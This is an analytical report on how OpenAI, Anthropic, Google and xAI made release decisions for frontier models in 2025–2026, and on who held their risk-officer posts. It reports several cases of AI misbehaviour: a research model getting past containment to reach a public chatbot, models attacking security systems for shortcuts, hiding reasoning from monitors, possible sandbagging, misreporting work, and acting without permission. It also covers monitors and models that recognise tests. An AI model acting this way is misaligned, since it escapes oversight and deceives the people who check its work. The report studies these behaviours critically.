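OpenAI probably served the purpose of the rule. It held its largest run, kept the strictest controls for Astra and moved safety research to the secured systems first. Its failure to update the framework before any model reached Critical, as it had once expected to, is harder to defend. That update would have set the standard before OpenAI had a model to sell. Instead, OpenAI developed the standard for Astra while preparing to release it, and then judged for itself that Astra met the standard.

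### The judgement that Astra was safe enough

OpenAI's evidence for the Critical designation was fairly clear. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires, was more mixed.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That score mainly measures the model itself, whereas the 97% that was not good enough for the invented model Alder was the score of a filter, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so fewer attacks should succeed against the whole system than against the model alone.

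OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard tasks and checked whether they would attack nearby security systems to find a shortcut. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the test related to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

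Other results in the system card were less reassuring. When testers told Astra to hide its reasoning from monitors, it did so better than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly trying to underperform on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would use them. AISI had too little time to complete the monitoring tests in which a model acts on its own over many steps, so the 2025 complaint about short testing times still had some basis in 2026.

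OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Both can be true, because a model can behave better on average and still do worse in a particular setting, but someone had to weigh these results before the launch. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI presented the outcome as something "we believe" and mentioned neither the SAG's advice nor who had accepted the residual risk.

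OpenAI limited the 3 September release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered Astra to businesses first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also monitored the model for unauthorised actions whenever customers used it with tools, and warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

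Those limits would show a safety officer's influence only if the officer had obtained them against the wishes of the business. OpenAI's executives could have chosen them without any objection from their advisers, because the limits had a commercial precedent. Semafor compared them to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, its strongest hacking model.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed in the laboratory

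On 20 September, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's containment failed again when a research model in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI gave its teams 30 minutes to dismiss an urgent alert or pause the work. Either this alert was not top priority, or the teams took far longer than the company expected. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

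OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, had told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She also said it was more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the interview at length.

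Despite its faults, GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", in Jain's word, and kept working when a task became difficult. She described a trade-off between this persistence and the faults in a statement reproduced in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Customers want a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are meant to stop it. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions.

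The framework could have justified withholding GPT-6.1. The versions released before and after it were both Critical in cybersecurity, so it probably was too, although OpenAI does not appear to have published a finding on this. If a model can break into well-protected systems and tends to exceed its authority, the SAG would have good reason to find the safeguards against misbehaviour insufficient.

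But OpenAI did not explain the decision that way. Jain spoke of the "extremely high bar" the company sets for models it ships to users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told CNBC that such a decision was a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Neither is known to have claimed that the model posed a risk of severe harm in the framework's sense. A model that falsely reports having checked a spreadsheet is unreliable, but that alone falls far short of such harm.

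By November, OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 as a model it had held back because the company needed more time to meet its "safety standards". This could still have been a product decision, since OpenAI has safety standards outside the framework. Most likely, the company judged quality and safety together in a separate decision, which the framework allowed but did not clearly require. Jain might not be able to rely on it as a precedent. If a later model were equally disobedient but much more profitable, an executive could argue that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 only because customers would have disliked it.

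### GPT-6.2 Astra and the unstated bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after withdrawing GPT-6.1. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

This misreporting is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than the model already on sale. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI never said how much misreporting was too much. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors. When the model proved easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, OpenAI adjusted what the model would refuse.

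GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. The company gave only a small, separately approved group access to the version that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, and it extended its monitoring. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting the weak results plainly but doubts that the monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the release. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised a higher score than Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days away from its share listing. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, but anyone who wanted another month to work on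 the model's honesty would have been asking for it when a delay was bad for business.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI has said tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has given no figures for either. Outsiders can work out some of the delay from the dates it has published.

| Decision | Time lost | Other known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning after the July incident | Two weeks | Engineering work to secure the research systems |
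| Hold on the largest training run | Until 28 August; OpenAI has not said when it began | Later versions of Astra delayed |
| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days after the finding of 7 August | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
| Stop after the September incident | 11 days | Not published |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | Between 17 and 47 days from the planned October release to GPT-6.2 | A lost product cycle for the top model |

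The 27 days are an upper limit on the delay because OpenAI has not published the launch date it had planned before the finding. If it had always planned to release Astra in late August, the delay was about a week.

The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 may have hurt OpenAI the most. thezvi thought that it left Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5.5 was already out, with a clear lead among the strongest models. But OpenAI still sold GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a more economical model of the GPT-6.1 generation. Withholding an upgrade does a company much less harm than withholding its only competitive product, so this case reveals little about whether OpenAI would do the latter.

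### Who decided

Several people explained these decisions in public, though they did not necessarily make them. The 7 August announcement is credited only to OpenAI. On 18 August, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki briefed reporters on the pauses, according to Axios. Jain and Altman both spoke about GPT-6.1.

Under the written rules, Altman or someone he had designated made the final decision on each release. Jain could have recommended withholding GPT-6.1, set the standard it failed to meet, or been the person Altman designated. She could also have been the executive best placed to explain a decision others had made. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, but this does not show who acted on them.

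The Head of Preparedness, whose job is to lead this kind of work, does not appear in any of these accounts. The reported end of the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, may be part of the reason. The SAG appears mainly in plans and general descriptions, and OpenAI has not published what the group recommended on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2.

### Why OpenAI held back

The Hugging Face incident is the best explanation for the first pauses, which began right after it and covered the kind of work that had led to it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a wider change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely. In the same article, Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem had proved more widespread than they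 first thought. His account is second-hand, but it fits the company's decision to examine its research projects one by one.

OpenAI's own testers contributed more to the August finding on Astra. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so without the testers' evaluations the company would have had no basis for treating it differently from GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, those results also had a consequence. The technical staff had influence early in the process, by producing a finding that executives would have found awkward to ignore.

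Government pressure may have played some part, but there is little evidence that it did. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. By that account, the company had already made its decision when it told the government. The government was then working out how to examine models before their release, which gave OpenAI a reason to look careful. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT on the same Monday that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1. The planned launch was at most a few weeks away by then, and the test results would have been a problem even without the lawsuit.

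Concern for its reputation would explain why OpenAI publicised its restraint. It gave the news of 7 August to Axios first and presented the pauses as "pacing", a word from a public letter on slowing AI that safety experts had signed. But the publicity also invited an unflattering comparison. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A company that only wanted to look safe might have delayed Astra quietly and given no reason.

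The GPT-6.1 decision comes closest to passing the test of influence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but did not do so after researchers objected to what they found. It is unclear whether executives still wanted to launch once they had seen the results. If Altman meant what he told CNBC, they did not, because a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. In that case, safety staff provided valuable facts that changed the plan, but nobody had to overrule the business. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and safety staff still wanted to stop.

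### A veto over training

On the day it withdrew GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for each frontier reinforcement learning run. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the documentation, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The proposals would also count incidents in the performance reviews of the people in charge of a run, giving them a personal stake in its safety. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The proposals also allow for written dissent. thezvi welcomed the separate vetoes but wanted to add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management would not hold all the power. This concern is sensible, because three executives who report to the same chief executive may be reluctant to disagree with him.

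OpenAI said it had begun to put the proposals into practice. In November it described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to employee use and one before public release. It also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

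The vetoes, however, cover only reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not extend to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The head of safety could therefore stop a training run but would have no equivalent veto over the launch of the finished model.

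## Release decisions at Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases alongside the chief executive, so an officer's influence on launches should be easier to find there than at OpenAI. Five Anthropic decisions between May 2025 and November 2026 are fairly well documented, and the company gave its reasons for them, but the RSO is not publicly known to have opposed the rest of the company over any of them. The best-known cases at Google and xAI concern safety documents published after the model's release, and they reveal even less about who could have objected.

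### Claude Opus 4 and the rule on insiders

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards defined in its policy at the time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Opus 4 as the first model the company deployed under ASL-3.

Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction that would require these safeguards. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that the next one might. The policy allowed Anthropic to apply a stricter standard than it was sure it needed, and starting early gave it practice in running the safeguards. It could still loosen them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

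The main protection was a set of filters against universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer a long series of dangerous questions. Anthropic did not design the filters to block single facts that anyone could look up, such as the formula for sarin. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that a thief would have to send out an unusual amount of data, which the security team could notice.

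Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the company's filters block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise more permissive models. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his comments. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway, which is good evidence that it takes the biological risk seriously. But it had been preparing for ASL-3 before Opus 4 was ready, and there is no known plan to launch the model without it, so the safeguards do not show that an officer changed the company's decision.

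Eight days before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic's new policy also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic's stated reason was that insiders mattered little to the biological danger. But it may have been unable to meet the requirement in time, since at the launch it listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it still had to improve. The RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, so if Anthropic followed its procedure, the RSO, who could have refused a launch that broke the requirement, helped to remove it.

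*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing another of its commitments. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken that commitment, since it was only treating Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3. A company that acts "as a precaution" gets credit for caution but may avoid other duties that a formal finding would trigger. A year later, OpenAI created a similar ambiguity when it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

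### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its maker initially withheld from the public altogether.

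Anthropic's most commercially costly known release decision was to delay models of this class. Amodei says the company had them in February and made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Four months is a long delay in a market where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that an immediate release would have made more economic sense.

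Restricting Mythos may also have helped Anthropic's business. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might begin with a few customers regardless of any concern about hacking. The announcement also advertised the model's abilities and gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with some of the largest technology firms. thezvi believed Anthropic's claims about the danger because the company had demonstrated many of the flaws and its partners would have exposed false claims. Those are good reasons to think Mythos was dangerous, but they are weaker evidence of why Anthropic restricted it, since a company can have both a true safety argument and a commercial one. Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of the sacrifices he lists.

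The restriction on Mythos also seems to have come from outside the main structure of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because none of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking. The RSO must approve "relevant" deployments, which could well include this one, but she could not have cited a hacking threshold to a reluctant chief executive. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 had a similar weakness as a precedent, because OpenAI did not tie the decision to its framework either.

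Anthropic later found a way to sell most of the abilities it had withheld. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more broadly, given the risk that people would misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons. This probably makes it easier for a risk officer to ask for limits, because the company can launch a protected version instead of giving up the launch. It also makes restricted releases less informative about an officer's power, because once a company routinely sells two versions of a model, the limits on one may be part of the original business plan.

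In June that year, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

### The August report and the case against a pause

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI described a pause in its work on Astra.

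Anthropic had nevertheless become less confident about its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also gave a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", but the company's best tests of that ability had become too easy to measure further progress.

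The gap in the filters shows that the RSO and the chief executive can approve a safeguard in good faith and still be wrong about whether it works. If the invented model Alder had launched with a filter that blocked 97% of attacks, and part of the filter had then stopped working, arguing over the missing two percentage points before launch would not have protected anyone from that failure. An officer needs people who check the safeguards after launch, as well as a say in the decision to launch.

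The condition that Anthropic must follow its safeguards also matters a lot, because the company has not always followed good practice. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several problems from that report. On one occasion, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic had also trained models in ways that pushed them to write reasoning that would please a grader. A model trained this way may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring.

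Axios reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that the incidents were mainly due to a configuration error, not misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

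*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic had itself slowed some training to improve safety. Slowing one kind of training is less than a pause, so this did not strictly contradict the company's August conclusion, but it moved Anthropic some way towards OpenAI's position within six weeks. The RSO may have argued for the slowdown, or Amodei may have wanted it from the start. On 12 September he had published an essay calling for a slower pace.

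### METR's review of the misalignment case

According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but did not. The research group METR reviewed parts of it anyway. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and tested Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July.

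The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not check the evidence against the company's own data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions.

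Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but disagreed about why. Anthropic's argument uses three reasons a misaligned model might fail to cause a catastrophe: it is not capable enough, it does not try, or the company's safeguards stop it. The reviewers relied mainly on the first and gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

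A company that is safe mainly because its models are weak becomes less safe as they improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, and a 1% chance that the model is skilled enough to cause a catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 0.02% (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01). If the next model has a 50% chance of being skilled enough, the risk rises to 1%, fifty times as much, even though the training and safeguards are just as good.

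Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that a model had unknown, severe misalignment affecting its behaviour everywhere, but thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did. It also listed reasons why the "very unlikely" judgement could be wrong. A model might have more hidden ability than Anthropic believed, abilities might jump suddenly in a larger model, and models might recognise tests more often than the company realised.

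In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the company was over the possibility that the model knew it was being tested. A model that knows this can behave well for the testers and differently for everyone else, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety.

In October the reviewers called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

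Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. It has promised outside evaluators more access in future, and the reviewers expected the terms for later work to be different.

The review is relevant to the RSO because she and the chief executive had to approve the August report. It doesn't show that they were wrong to approve it, since METR agreed that the risk was low. But an officer who wanted better evidence before approving the report would have had plenty of grounds to wait. The RSO may have raised some of the same points in private and still approved the report because she accepted that the models were too weak to be very dangerous.

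### The November judgements on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold for known weapons. Crossing the higher threshold would have called for further protections but would not have automatically stopped the release.

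The threshold for automated research was harder to judge, because a model can reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

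METR had much better access for this review than for the October one. It interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal surveys, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the review's main results. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the company's use of AI probably explained most of the current acceleration.

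That interval includes a doubling, so Anthropic would not have met the threshold at the lower end but would have comfortably passed it at the upper end. Deciding whether it had met the threshold required judgement, even with some of the best data available. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought, on her own reading, that Anthropic had already crossed it. By 10 November, Anthropic had stated the same conclusion in its prospectus. If METR's suspicion about July was right, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late.

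METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied to the November findings in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are credible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one influenced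 a particular redaction.

These redactions could matter because, under Anthropic's policy, heavy redaction of a Risk Report on a model over the research threshold can make an outside review compulsory. If Anthropic's next Risk Report is redacted as heavily, the RSO will have clear grounds to trigger that review, which is one of her few independent powers.

### The RSO's known part in the five decisions

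The written rules establish more about the RSO's role in these decisions than any account of what she did.

| Decision | The RSO's role under the rules | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Approve with the chief executive | Anthropic's announcement does not mention the RSO |
| The narrower security rule, May 2025 | Propose changes with the chief executive; the board approves | No separate view from the RSO |
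| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Approve relevant deployments with the chief executive | No published recommendation |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Approve with the chief executive | Her approval follows from the procedure; no known reservations |
| Judgements on Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Approve relevant deployments and interpret the policy | No published recommendation |

The record of these decisions is consistent with a Responsible Scaling Officer who made all of them or one who signed whatever the chief executive gave her. Mythos Preview is the most likely case of real influence by the officer, because the delay was long and expensive. But Amodei defends the decision to delay as his own strategy, so he may not have needed persuading.

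### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. For about three weeks, people could use one of the strongest models in the world without any published account of its safety tests. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model internally. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit.

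Google published its documentation late, but its approvers may still have had full test results in March. The public had to wait for those results because Google had labeled the model "experimental", even though ordinary users could soon use it. If a company can postpone its documentation by choosing a label, whoever chooses the label has some power over outside scrutiny. The published framework does not say who chooses it.

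Google was more open about another model that August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem. It reported in the model card that the model had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it added safeguards. Google offered the model only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, but the extra computing power that longer reasoning uses is enough to explain that limit. The safeguards are therefore better evidence of caution than the limit on who could buy the model.

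Google has since allowed some outside examination. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial assessment, with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating outside their control. Such an assessment can reveal weak safeguards, but it was not designed to establish whether anyone at Google had tried to stop a launch.

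### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, the company's chatbot on the social network X had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later, but the incident did not stop the launch. Offensive posts are far below the level of harm that safety frameworks cover. They were still an obvious reason for someone responsible for risk to ask for a short delay, and if anybody at xAI did, they failed.

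Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a model card, and Stelling and colleagues later cited this as an example of a company failing to do what it had promised. xAI published the card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It released Grok 4 Fast that September and Grok 4.1 in November with model cards.

The later cards show that xAI could document a model on time, but neither they nor the company's framework identified who accepted the remaining risk. At Anthropic, by contrast, outsiders know which two people to ask about a release. xAI was also not among the four companies in METR's assessment of early 2026.

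### Objections that stay inside the company

Companies have good reasons to announce restraint, since it reassures customers and governments and explains why a product is late. They have little reason to disclose that they overruled a risk officer. Much of Amodei's list of costly decisions is persuasive, but a chief executive would naturally publish such a list, and he is unlikely to add the warnings he rejected.

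This can greatly affect the evidence. Suppose the officer at Alder's maker objects to ten launches over three years and gets her way four times. The company announces four careful releases and does not mention the other six disputes. At a second company, an officer objects four times and wins every time. Outsiders see four careful releases at both companies, although the first officer won only 40% of her disputes. At a third company, nobody objects, but a chip shortage limits four launches. If that company also cites safety as the reason, its record looks the same.

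Companies sometimes withhold a model without explaining why. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased model called "Model 2", and thezvi could only discuss possible reasons the company had kept it back. It might have been too dangerous, too expensive to run or unfinished. Such a decision could result from a risk officer's successful objection or from routine product planning.

Disagreements sometimes become public when people leave. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He then resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The Astra card does not show whether its lead writer had such doubts. Robinson is not known to have tried to stop a particular launch, so his resignation is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's culture than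 about its release decisions. Resignations are also a biased sample, since they leave out people who lost an argument and stayed, perhaps because they hoped to win the next one or did not want to give up their shares.

Outside reviewers can help only as far as their terms allow. Anthropic could veto METR's October review, so a severe review might never have appeared, and the public might not have known it existed. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. This is an improvement because readers at least know where the gaps are.

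Cotra argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI, but the same approach would work for release decisions. A company could wait until some months after each release, when the commercial details matter less, to publish the planned launch date, the officer's recommendation and the final decision. It could keep the technical details of a dangerous ability secret and still disclose that its officer had advised against the launch.

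## Who has held the risk posts, and what happened to them

Three people have led preparedness at OpenAI since October 2023. None lasted a year, and the post has apparently been empty since about the end of July 2026. Anthropic has had two Responsible Scaling Officers (RSOs) in roughly the same period, both co-founders who also held another senior job.

### Three Heads of Preparedness

OpenAI created its preparedness team in October 2023 to find and reduce catastrophic risks before deploying its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Its first leader was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. In July 2024 the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it. The Information reported the move in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head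 of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, describes it more gently, as a reassignment to a role in which safety was still a related part of the work.

OpenAI had put Madry on its new Safety and Security Committee only two months before the move, and he stayed at the company for almost two more years, which suggests it had not lost all confidence in him. But a former senior employee later told a journalist that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. If that is right, the power probably came from Madry himself rather than his title, since nobody is known to have said the same of his successors.

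Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing version 2 of its framework, which it published the day after his announcement.

The company left his post empty for about ten months. A spokesperson said it had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread the preparedness work across several teams. So few people had noticed Candela that Rogelberg, writing in December 2025, still called Madry the previous head.

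Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the vacancy on 27 December 2025. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that it would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". The pay suggests that OpenAI wanted a senior person, though the equity would give that person a stake in profitable launches.

Tang (2026) reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Altman named Dylan Scandinaro to the job on 3 February 2026. Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025 and before that was a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role" and said the two would work closely on changes across the whole company.

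About six months later, Scandinaro no longer had the title. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness. By 18 August, Engadget's understanding was that he no longer held the post (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). He stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves, Infobae reports. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a new title for him or a reason for the change.

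| Period | Head of Preparedness | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | About 9 months | OpenAI moved him to AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About 8 months | He became an intern on a healthcare team |
| Late March 2025 to 3 February 2026 | Nobody | About 10 months | OpenAI advertised the job in December |
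| 3 February to about the end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | About 6 months | He moved to work on self-improving AI |
| About the end of July to early December 2026 | Apparently nobody | About 4 months | OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor |

The average tenure was therefore just under eight months, and the post was empty for about 14 of its first 37 months. The timing of the gaps matters more than their length, because OpenAI published version 2 of its framework and launched o3 during the first gap and made all its release decisions on the Astra models during the second. This probably explains why the public accounts of the Astra decisions don't mention a Head of Preparedness. Scandinaro may have advised on those decisions in his new job, but without the authority of his old one.

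Madry returned to OpenAI in October 2026. He had left in May to work on how AI could change the economy, and he said the break had been more like a sabbatical, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He thought AI had since entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to help work out how the pace of progress should affect OpenAI's strategy. This does not appear to be his old post, and a strategic adviser to the chief scientist might have more influence over a launch than a Head of Preparedness, or none.

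### The July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke ran safety systems, a larger part of OpenAI's safety work than preparedness. It included preparedness evaluations and work on making models behave as intended. He joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In the second week of July 2026, he told staff that he was leaving.

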